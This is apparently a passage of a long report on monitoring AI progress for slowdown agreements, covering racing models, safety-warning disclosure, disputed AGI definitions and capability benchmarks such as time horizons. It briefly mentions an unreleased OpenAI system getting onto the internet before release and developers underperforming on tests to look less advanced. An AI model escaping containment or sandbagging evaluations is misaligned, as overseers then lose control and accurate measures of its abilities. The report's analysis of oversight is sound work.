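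When two firms are tied at the threshold, their profits grow at rate α − β if both race and g(α − β) if both pace. Pacing therefore lowers their profit growth rate by (1 − g)(α − β) but avoids the danger. Fudenberg and Koh convert the rising danger of a race into an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. Pacing together is worth at least as much to the firms as racing if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 5% a year when g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1.

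That compares only what the two firms would earn together. Whether either strategy is an equilibrium is a separate matter, because each firm also asks what it could gain by changing course alone. The results fall into three regions:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β):** Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is not.
- **Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
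- **Above (1 − g)α:** Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not.

The first cutoff happens to equal the one for joint payoffs. The second is higher because a leader that slows down alone loses growth at rate (1 − g)α. In a joint slowdown it would recover part of that loss, since its rival's slower progress would reduce its profit less. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the second cutoff is 15% a year.

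Monitoring can help most in the middle region, which is another stag hunt. Below 5%, the firms would race even if they could see everything, so only a change in their incentives would slow them down.

If the frontier is too far above the threshold, firms lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, and even those that follow the pacing strategy race. With the values above, a discount rate of 15% and a constant hazard of 10% above the threshold, tied firms will pause only if they are less than about 1.6 years of full-speed work above it. A monitoring system introduced after that point can't bring about a pause in this model.

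### Hidden progress

Firms can hold each other to a slow pace if each goes slowly as long as the other does and races if the other speeds up. But they can only do this if they can see when the other speeds up. In a second version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a time L, until the firm deploys it.

A firm that secretly starts racing moves at speed 1 instead of g until its rival finds out, after a lag of L. By then the firm is (1 − g)L ahead. The rival can start racing too, but both firms then move at the same top speed, so the rival never catches up. With g = 0.5 and a lag of two years, the cheating firm gains a permanent lead equal to one year of work at full speed. A longer lag allows a bigger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

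With the same made-up numbers, their formulas give the following results:

| Constant hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium if progress is visible at once | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | Racing | None |
| 6% a year | Racing or pacing | About 1 year |
| 10% a year | Racing or pacing | About 5.8 years |
| 20% a year | Pacing | Any |

In the third row, pacing is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit. Cheating is worth only 6.7 times that profit if the rival sees it at once, but its value rises with the lag and reaches 10 times at about 5.8 years. In the last row, however, any lag makes joint racing an equilibrium again, no matter how high the hazard.

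These lags are surprisingly generous. A six-month lag would raise the hazard needed for pacing only from 5% to about 5.5%. But the model assumes that top speed never changes. If AI systems accelerate AI research, six hidden months could produce a much larger lead. The model also assumes that a hidden system causes no danger before deployment, but the OpenAI system got onto the internet before its release. Both points make early access to internal work more valuable than it appears in the table.

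Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, follow their internal research. A firm might welcome this even though it would lose the chance to cheat, because its rival would then have less reason to race.

### Waiting for the other to stop first

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can stop but never restart. Danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard equals the growth in profit from a little more progress. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see this and want to stop too.

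If news that a firm has stopped takes time to reach its rival, the firm that stops first is at a disadvantage, because the rival keeps advancing and profiting while the danger continues. When the news is slow enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes.

In the numerical example, this happens only if a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Learning it within 15 periods is a very easy standard to meet, but the example is extreme because disaster arrives after one period on average if the firms keep racing, and each firm is certain that its rival is rational.

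The result changes when each firm suspects that the other might never stop, whatever it sees. Faster news then helps a firm that is willing to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until it sees the other stop, and if both firms wait in this way, neither stops.

Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. In the same example, the results depend on the average delay:

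- **More than about 2.3 periods:** The firms can agree to stop at the same moment, because waiting for proof would take too long. They may also race forever.
- **Between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods:** Waiting for proof is now cheap enough to ruin a simultaneous stop, but the news is still too slow for either firm to stop first. Every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- **Less than about 0.6 periods:** One firm can afford to stop first and count on a rational rival to follow.

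So a modest improvement in monitoring can make things worse. This isn't a general case against monitoring, because in the example the problem arises only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between roughly 7% and 12%. If the hazard is 0.6 per period instead of 1, the same formulas give a range of about 34–42%. When firms put the chance above the range, faster news never makes racing the only outcome.

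### What a safety warning gives away

Monitoring also covers dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and helped defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". Whatever Anthropic's motives were, competitors also learned from the warning that the company had a model able to find such flaws.

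Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that has verifiable evidence that its AI is dangerous and can publish a warning, which helps defenders. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival that sees the warning also learns that the lab is probably advanced. The rival then decides whether to bring forward its own research. The confirmed danger is a reason not to hurry, but the fear of falling behind may outweigh it.

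Consider a case with these values:

- **q = 0.8:** the chance that a lab with dangerous findings is advanced.
- **u = 0.5:** how likely the rival must think it is that the lab is advanced before speeding up is worthwhile.
- **K_H = 2 and K_L = 1:** what an advanced lab and a less advanced lab lose if the rival speeds up.
- **b = 1:** what a lab gains from giving a warning.
- **C = 4:** the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. Every cost from 0 to 4 is equally likely.

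If the rival speeds up after a share x of warnings, a lab gives a warning only when its cost is below b − Kx. If the rival never sped up, both kinds of lab would warn 25% of the time, and 80% of warnings would come from advanced labs, which would give the rival a good reason to speed up. If it sped up after more than half of warnings, no advanced lab would give one, so the rival would know that every warning came from a less advanced lab and would have no reason to speed up.

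In between, there is a point where the rival is indifferent. Ding shows that it speeds up after a share x = b/b† of warnings, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 7/3.

The rival therefore speeds up after 3/7 (about 43%) of warnings. Advanced labs, which defenders most need to hear from, report about 3.6% of their dangerous findings, a quarter of the rate for less advanced labs (about 14.3%). These values also allow an equilibrium in which no lab gives a warning, because every lab expects a warning to make its rival speed up.

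Paying labs to report more doesn't solve the problem. If a reward raises b from 1 to 1.5, both kinds of lab report 50% more often, but the rival now speeds up after 64% of warnings. Half of the warnings still come from advanced labs, so someone who studied only the published warnings wouldn't notice that the race had intensified.

A confidential channel works better, because defenders can act on a report without the rival seeing it. It may reach fewer defenders, so suppose that a lab gains 0.8 from a confidential report instead of 1:

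| Available channel | Advanced labs that report | Less advanced labs that report | Public warnings after which the rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public only | 3.6% | 14.3% | 43% |
| Public and confidential | 20% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Confidential only | 20% | 20% | No public warnings |

When both channels are available, less advanced labs report publicly, while most advanced labs that report do so confidentially. Public warnings remain just as revealing as without the confidential channel, since half of them still come from advanced labs, but the rival speeds up after far fewer of them. If it sped up more often, advanced labs would all switch to the confidential channel, and public warnings would no longer be a sign of progress.

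Ding finds that voluntary public warnings still reduce accident risk overall, even when some make the rival speed up, as long as a lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Outside rewards can change that result by encouraging warnings that do more harm than good because of their effects on competition. In Ding's numerical example, adding a confidential channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

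All this assumes that confidential reports don't leak. The model also includes only one rival, which never gives warnings of its own. If the lab's lead were too large to overcome, news of the lab's progress could discourage the rival instead of speeding it up.

There is some evidence that companies react to such news. Ding cites OpenAI's account that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But public records don't show whether Anthropic's April warning changed OpenAI's plans.

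A rival's silence can also be misleading. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a two-stage project whose first stage may be impossible. A firm that solves the first stage early publishes its solution to claim the reward, while one that solves it later keeps quiet, hoping that its rival will give up. A quiet rival may therefore be stuck, or it may be ahead and hiding it. The model doesn't include the risk of a shared disaster, but its result is still a good reason not to rely on voluntary announcements to track progress toward AGI.

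### What to share, with whom, and when

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, it is better to publish how capable each developer is while the outcome of the race still depends mostly on luck. Publishing this becomes more dangerous once a small lead can decide the race, at least if developers can respond only by cutting corners on safety.

The two models by Fudenberg and Koh support telling competitors quickly whether their rivals are slowing down. According to the later model, this reporting should start before the frontier is far above the safety threshold and should cover labs' internal AI models. In the earlier model, modestly faster reporting may backfire if trust is very low. Ding's model supports giving defenders evidence of danger as soon as a lab has it, through a confidential channel if that can protect enough people.

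These recommendations are mostly compatible. A company that learns late in the race that its rival is just behind may cut its safety tests. If the two companies have already agreed to slow down, the same information can reassure each that the other isn't cheating. It therefore seems sensible to agree on a response before sharing detailed information about capabilities.

The companies may not need to see those details. If two tied firms have agreed on a pace, each only needs to know whether the other is keeping to it. An outside evaluator could examine both firms' internal AI models and tell each firm whether the other is complying, while passing evidence of danger to defenders. The evaluator would have to be fast and trusted by both sides, and none of these models of the race tests how well such an arrangement would work.

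## Deciding what counts as AGI

Companies that promise to slow down as AGI approaches have to agree on what AGI is, but even people at the same company disagree. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing AGI, Brockman said the word no longer had any bearing on the company's contract with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual idea, according to a Chinese-language commentary, Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). Another OpenAI executive put progress at 80%, and a third expected AGI by the end of the year. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. There is no generally accepted test for AGI, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Brockman and Huang didn't name a test or a definition.

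People also use the term for two different qualities, how many kinds of task a system can handle and how well it handles them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic alone, while the first large language models would attempt almost any task but did many of them badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, cares mainly about breadth, and he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived when machines started to have language. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first. A treaty that took effect "at AGI" would have started years ago under Agüera y Arcas's definition but might still be years away under Bach's.

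### The main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to what investors care about, but its terms are open to argument. "Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages. If physical work counts, a system that only uses a computer may never qualify. What counts as economically valuable also changes, because work loses much of its value once machines can do it cheaply, and the work that remains valuable is whatever they can't yet do.

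Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grid in 2023, called Levels of AGI. One side of the grid separates narrow systems from general ones. The other has five levels of performance above "no AI":

- **Emerging:** about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- **Expert:** at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
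- **Virtuoso:** at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone.

A general system has to reach a given level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The DeepMind researchers placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at the Emerging level. According to the summary of their principles in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it doesn't matter how a system does its tasks, whether it is conscious, or whether anyone has deployed it. They leave out deployment because legal or ethical concerns can keep a capable system off the market. This suits monitoring well, because an internal model can count as AGI before its developer releases it.

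*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its standard on the tests psychologists give to people. It defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten areas, following a theory that psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on test results. Each area is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

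| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total can hide a missing ability. GPT-5 scored zero in one of the ten areas because it couldn't reliably store new information from recent experience. A later model with the same zero and full marks elsewhere would score 90% and seem close to AGI, even if it couldn't remember the previous day's work. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions this kind of averaging. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 drops from 57% to zero. That seems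 too harsh, but there is no neutral way to decide how much one missing ability should lower the total.

The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, which the scale tests from arithmetic to calculus, so later models cannot raise the score by doing research mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit because they wanted to measure human-level ability, and they left others to measure economic effects.

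Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Because the definition depends partly on chips, the same model could meet it at one company but not at another with fewer chips.

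The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, tracks several milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The company would then advance as fast as it would have with human coders who had no AI help. Another is the top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The Automated Coder is easier to recognise because it involves only one kind of work at a few companies.

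### One model, several verdicts

As of late 2026, the leading models are exceptionally good at mathematics. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which the company then used Astra to formalise and verify. But mathematics is only one of several fields that Amodei requires, and it counts for little under OpenAI's charter because few jobs involve proving theorems.

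Learning is harder to judge. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player has to work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone who applies a definition of AGI therefore has to decide whether "the system" includes that software. Astra also invented its own notation to keep track of the environments, but Huxiu reports that it discards the notation after use and can't build on it in later tasks.

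The gap between what a model can do and what an employer could rely on is widest for whole jobs. In November, Mollick asked in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could match most human experts across most of the intellectual work people do on a computer. He told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and proposed a service that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects were getting funding. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. But he stopped before the business opened because he worried it would take customers' money and deliver poor work.

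He also had the model rebuild a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and a later one was a children's game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but didn't detect any of them itself. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

One person's tests of one model don't prove much, but other evidence points the same way. Huxiu describes a small AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave without question and lost $62,000 in four months. The same commentary reports that Astra can work alone for 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) concluded from the evidence at Astra's launch that nobody had shown Astra to be superior at most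 economically valuable work, and called it "proto-AGI".

Applied to the best public models of late 2026, the definitions give roughly these results:

| Definition | Weight of research-level mathematics | Cost of not learning over time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Small | Depends on the job | Not shown |
| Levels of AGI, at Competent | One kind of task among many | May be enough to fail | Disputed |
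| Hendrycks and colleagues | None beyond calculus | At most 10 points of 100 | Not AGI if memory storage is still missing |
| Amodei's powerful AI | One field among several | High, on tasks that last weeks | Met in mathematics, not shown across fields |
| Automated Coder | None | High, on a large body of code | Outsiders can't tell |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | One kind of task among many | Enough to fail | No |

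The dispute over Levels of AGI arises because the DeepMind researchers left the choice of tasks for later. A person who tests mostly mathematics and programming will rate these models far above Competent, while one who tests learning over time may rate them below it. Hendrycks and colleagues use a clearer standard, the well-educated adult, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that their definition leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs well when a person prompts it.

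More testing would settle some of these verdicts, but not all, because two people can accept every score above and still disagree on whether Astra is AGI. If a costly pause depended on the answer, each company would find plausible arguments for the definition that suited it. They could also argue about which model to test. AGI Society points out that Astra doesn't get credit for what OpenAI's stronger internal model did. That is fair when the question is about Astra, but a rival or a regulator would want to know what OpenAI could do with all its models together.

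### The contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial stake in the definition of AGI, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from Microsoft's investment in July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

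The charter was too vague for that purpose. A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which the press revealed in December 2024, counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

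OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause from their deal on 27 April 2026. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone. Brockman's answer in September is consistent with this.

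Two companies with excellent lawyers and a shared interest in clarity tried a profit figure and a panel's judgment as tests for AGI, but eventually chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easy to enforce but useless for monitoring, because they don't depend on progress.

The panel is more promising, though a slowdown agreement would need a different version of it. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, since Microsoft would then lose rights, so the panel only needed to check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. A developer that had promised to stop at AGI would lose by declaring it and might never do so, so the panel would need the power to open an investigation itself.

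### A government that renamed AI

A White House executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that aren't statutes. Researchers use superintelligence to mean AI that far outperforms the best people, but the order applies the term to everything that federal law already defines as AI. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, so a program that recommends films would qualify.

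The executive order renaming AI "super intelligence" changes the government's terminology but not which technologies the law covers, according to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has to propose a new legal definition to Congress. He had 60 days, until 28 November, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). There was no public sign of a draft by 6 December, when *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that most officials were complying but the State and Energy departments still mixed the two terms on their websites. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would do the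 same.

The order could cause real trouble for an agreement. Six days before the president signed it, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two progressive lawmakers wanted to ban superintelligence. Under the executive branch's new terminology, that ban would cover even film recommendations. Any treaty or statute that uses the word will have to define it, and so will the translations.

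### What makes a good milestone

A milestone for monitoring AI should be clear enough that opponents would agree on whether someone had reached it. It should also matter to what people are worried about, and measure that directly. The bar exam, for example, is a good proxy for legal skill in people but a poor one in machines, since GPT-4 could pass it but couldn't practise law. Finally, there should be no trivial way to reach the milestone. Publishing a book would fail this requirement, because a program called Racter had one in print in 1984. The book was mostly nonsense, and readers were interested only because a computer had written it.

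The $100 billion profit test would be clear if it required OpenAI's systems to have earned the money. The companies wrote only that the systems had to be *able* to generate it, which could be disputed in court. Profit mattered to the investors, but it is a poor proxy for intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a mediocre chatbot with enough advertising. It could also build a system that outperforms every scientist and earn nothing from it by keeping it in-house.

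One milestone based on real work would require an AI to fix half of a random sample of open bug reports from public software projects, with each project's maintainers accepting the fixes. This is fairly clear and tests a skill that AI companies use to build their next models. Random sampling stops a developer from choosing only spelling mistakes, although the sample should give more weight to bugs that would take a person days to fix. The main flaw is that the test gets harder as AI improves, because once AI has fixed the easy bugs, only harder ones remain. A 50% score therefore requires more skill each year. Freezing the list would solve that problem, but the solutions would gradually end up in the training data.

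Testing a system on very different tasks makes a fluke less likely. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten such tasks and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

However, these tests were mostly designed for developers who might overstate their progress. Under a slowdown agreement, a developer would prefer to look less advanced than it is, and faking a failure is much easier than faking a success. For example, a developer could leave bugs unfixed or postpone its profits. The tester would have to control how the test is run and be confident that the model was performing as well as it could.

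### Dangerous abilities instead of AGI

One option is to avoid the trouble of defining AGI by basing thresholds on specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make biological weapons. A model that can find flaws in widely used software is dangerous whether or not it can remember earlier conversations. Narrow thresholds also make it easier to choose a response. If a model is good at finding software flaws, its developer can restrict access until defenders have fixed the flaws it finds, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April.

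Recent experience supports this approach. OpenAI delayed training in 2026 because of specific cybersecurity risks from its models, without having to decide whether any of them was AGI.

The US government also avoids the question when it decides which models count as frontier. Under an order from June 2026, the National Security Agency and two other bodies are to develop a secret benchmark for this purpose, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Developers in the voluntary scheme can ask whether a model they are working on is likely to qualify. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the result. Chinese companies would be unlikely to slow down based only on an American intelligence agency's assessment.

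The best argument against relying only on a list of dangerous abilities is that general progress can bring abilities nobody thought to include. Several moderate abilities may also be dangerous in combination, even if each stays below its threshold. Developers are racing for the commercial and military value of a system that can do most things, and a list of dangers doesn't show how close they are to that prize. In the RAND model, cooperation becomes harder as the prize gets nearer, so countries need some idea of how much time they have left. A threshold for a dangerous ability may also be reached too late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms no longer pause once they are too far above the safety threshold.

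This is a good argument for measuring general progress, but a weak one for making "AGI" the point at which everyone has to stop. Specific abilities make better triggers because the parties can agree on them without first agreeing on the nature of intelligence. Broad measures are more useful for judging how soon the next trigger is likely to come, and a disputed weighting or a missing task list matters much less for that purpose. Automated AI research is relevant to both uses, since it is a specific ability that would speed up progress in all the others.

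## Measuring what AI systems can do

An agreed threshold needs a number that both sides accept, and most of the candidates come from benchmarks. A raw benchmark score makes a poor threshold because 70% on one test can be harder to reach than 90% on another. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. A test used in a five-year agreement would probably saturate before the agreement ended.

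METR, the evaluator that had little time with o3, tries to get around both problems by expressing a model's ability in human working time.

### From timing people to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. A review on emptysqua.re, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reports that the professionals had at most eight hours and earned extra for speed or success. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, ignoring failed attempts.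 In a hypothetical case where three people finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up, the task counts as 60 minutes long, the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90.

Next, the model tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write out the formula. With all logarithms to base 2, which only rescales α and β, it is

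log₂(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means p falls faster as tasks get longer.

Take an invented model with α = 6 and β = 1. Each doubling of the task's length halves its odds of success:

| Time the task takes people | Chance that the invented model succeeds |
|---|---|
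| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 20% |

The 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β), or 64 minutes, and the 80% time horizon is 16 minutes. Real models show a similar gap. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) put the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% one. An agreement that mentioned "an eight-hour time horizon" without giving the success rate would be ambiguous and could cause disputes.

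The horizon measures how hard a task is by the time people need to do it, though it is often mistaken for the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish in a fraction of the time people need. The people in the comparison are newcomers, such as freelancers, who lack the background that a regular employee has. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

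These are some of the published 50% horizons:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026, restricted | at least 16 hours |
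| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The last figure comes from a new set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Even so, few charts in AI have had as much political effect. Nguyen and Fithian credit the chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

### Where the tasks run out

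METR can measure a model's time horizon only if its task set includes many tasks that the model fails. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit on its estimate. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as insisting that the group meant it when it called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

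The replacement arrived on 20 November, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Huxiu's figure for Astra was only 12 hours, probably because the tasks were different. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

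*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less certain. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

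When horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress, so a response tied to a threshold would come about four months early or late. Even the much wider range for Opus 4.6 corresponds to about 13 months. Whether a timing error of this size is acceptable depends on how much time the response needs.

A tenfold increase in the time horizon can also reflect a larger or smaller gain in ability, depending on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They also note that METR relied on expert estimates for the 29% of the 228 tasks that had no valid human times.

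### Combining many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, another way to deal with saturation, combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model is rated more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark is rated more difficult if capable models do badly on it. A statistical fit estimates capability and difficulty together.

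In a simplified version, a model of capability C is expected to score 1/(1 + e^(D − C)) on a benchmark of difficulty D. Suppose there are two benchmarks and three models. Model A scores 60% on the easy benchmark and doesn't take the hard one. Model B scores 90% on the easy one and 30% on the hard one. Model C takes only the hard one and scores 60%. If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, Model A's capability is 0.4 and Model B's is 2.2. Model B's 30% on the hard benchmark implies a difficulty of 3.0, so Model C's capability is 3.4.

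The index can now place Model A and Model C on the same scale even though they were never tested on the same benchmark, and it can compare models years apart in the same way. But this comparison depends entirely on Model B, which was tested on both benchmarks. If few models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, the link between the benchmarks is weak.

Epoch AI calculates that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering). Models without this ability have gained 6 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which has its own index, also ranked Fable 5.2 first and Astra second that month.

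The index can also measure how far apart competitors are. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In the public-information version of the 2013 race model, the gap between first and second place determines how careful the leader is. Publishing the gap might therefore affect the race, though the index covers only models that outsiders can test.

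A shared index would help companies agree on a threshold, but they may not all be using the same one. Anthropic runs its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and a reference page titled *Epoch AI* warns that the scores from that version aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the deeper objection that no scale of AI capability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. A higher score is evidence that a model is better, but not that it is twice as good or that progress has doubled in speed.

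Lewis's objection applies in full to agreements with rules that take effect when progress speeds up, because measuring a speedup requires equal units. A rule that takes effect when a model passes a given score only needs the scores to rank models correctly. Time horizons have real units, but Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that each extra hour of human work doesn't add the same amount of difficulty.

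### Tests on paid work

Neither measure directly shows whether anyone would pay for the result. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total and were worth over $140,000. The average project therefore took about 25 hours and cost a little under $600.

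An AI agent gets the whole project and produces a finished product. Three people each compare it with what a paid professional delivered, and the majority decides whether it is at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work meets that standard. Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agree 94.4% of the time.

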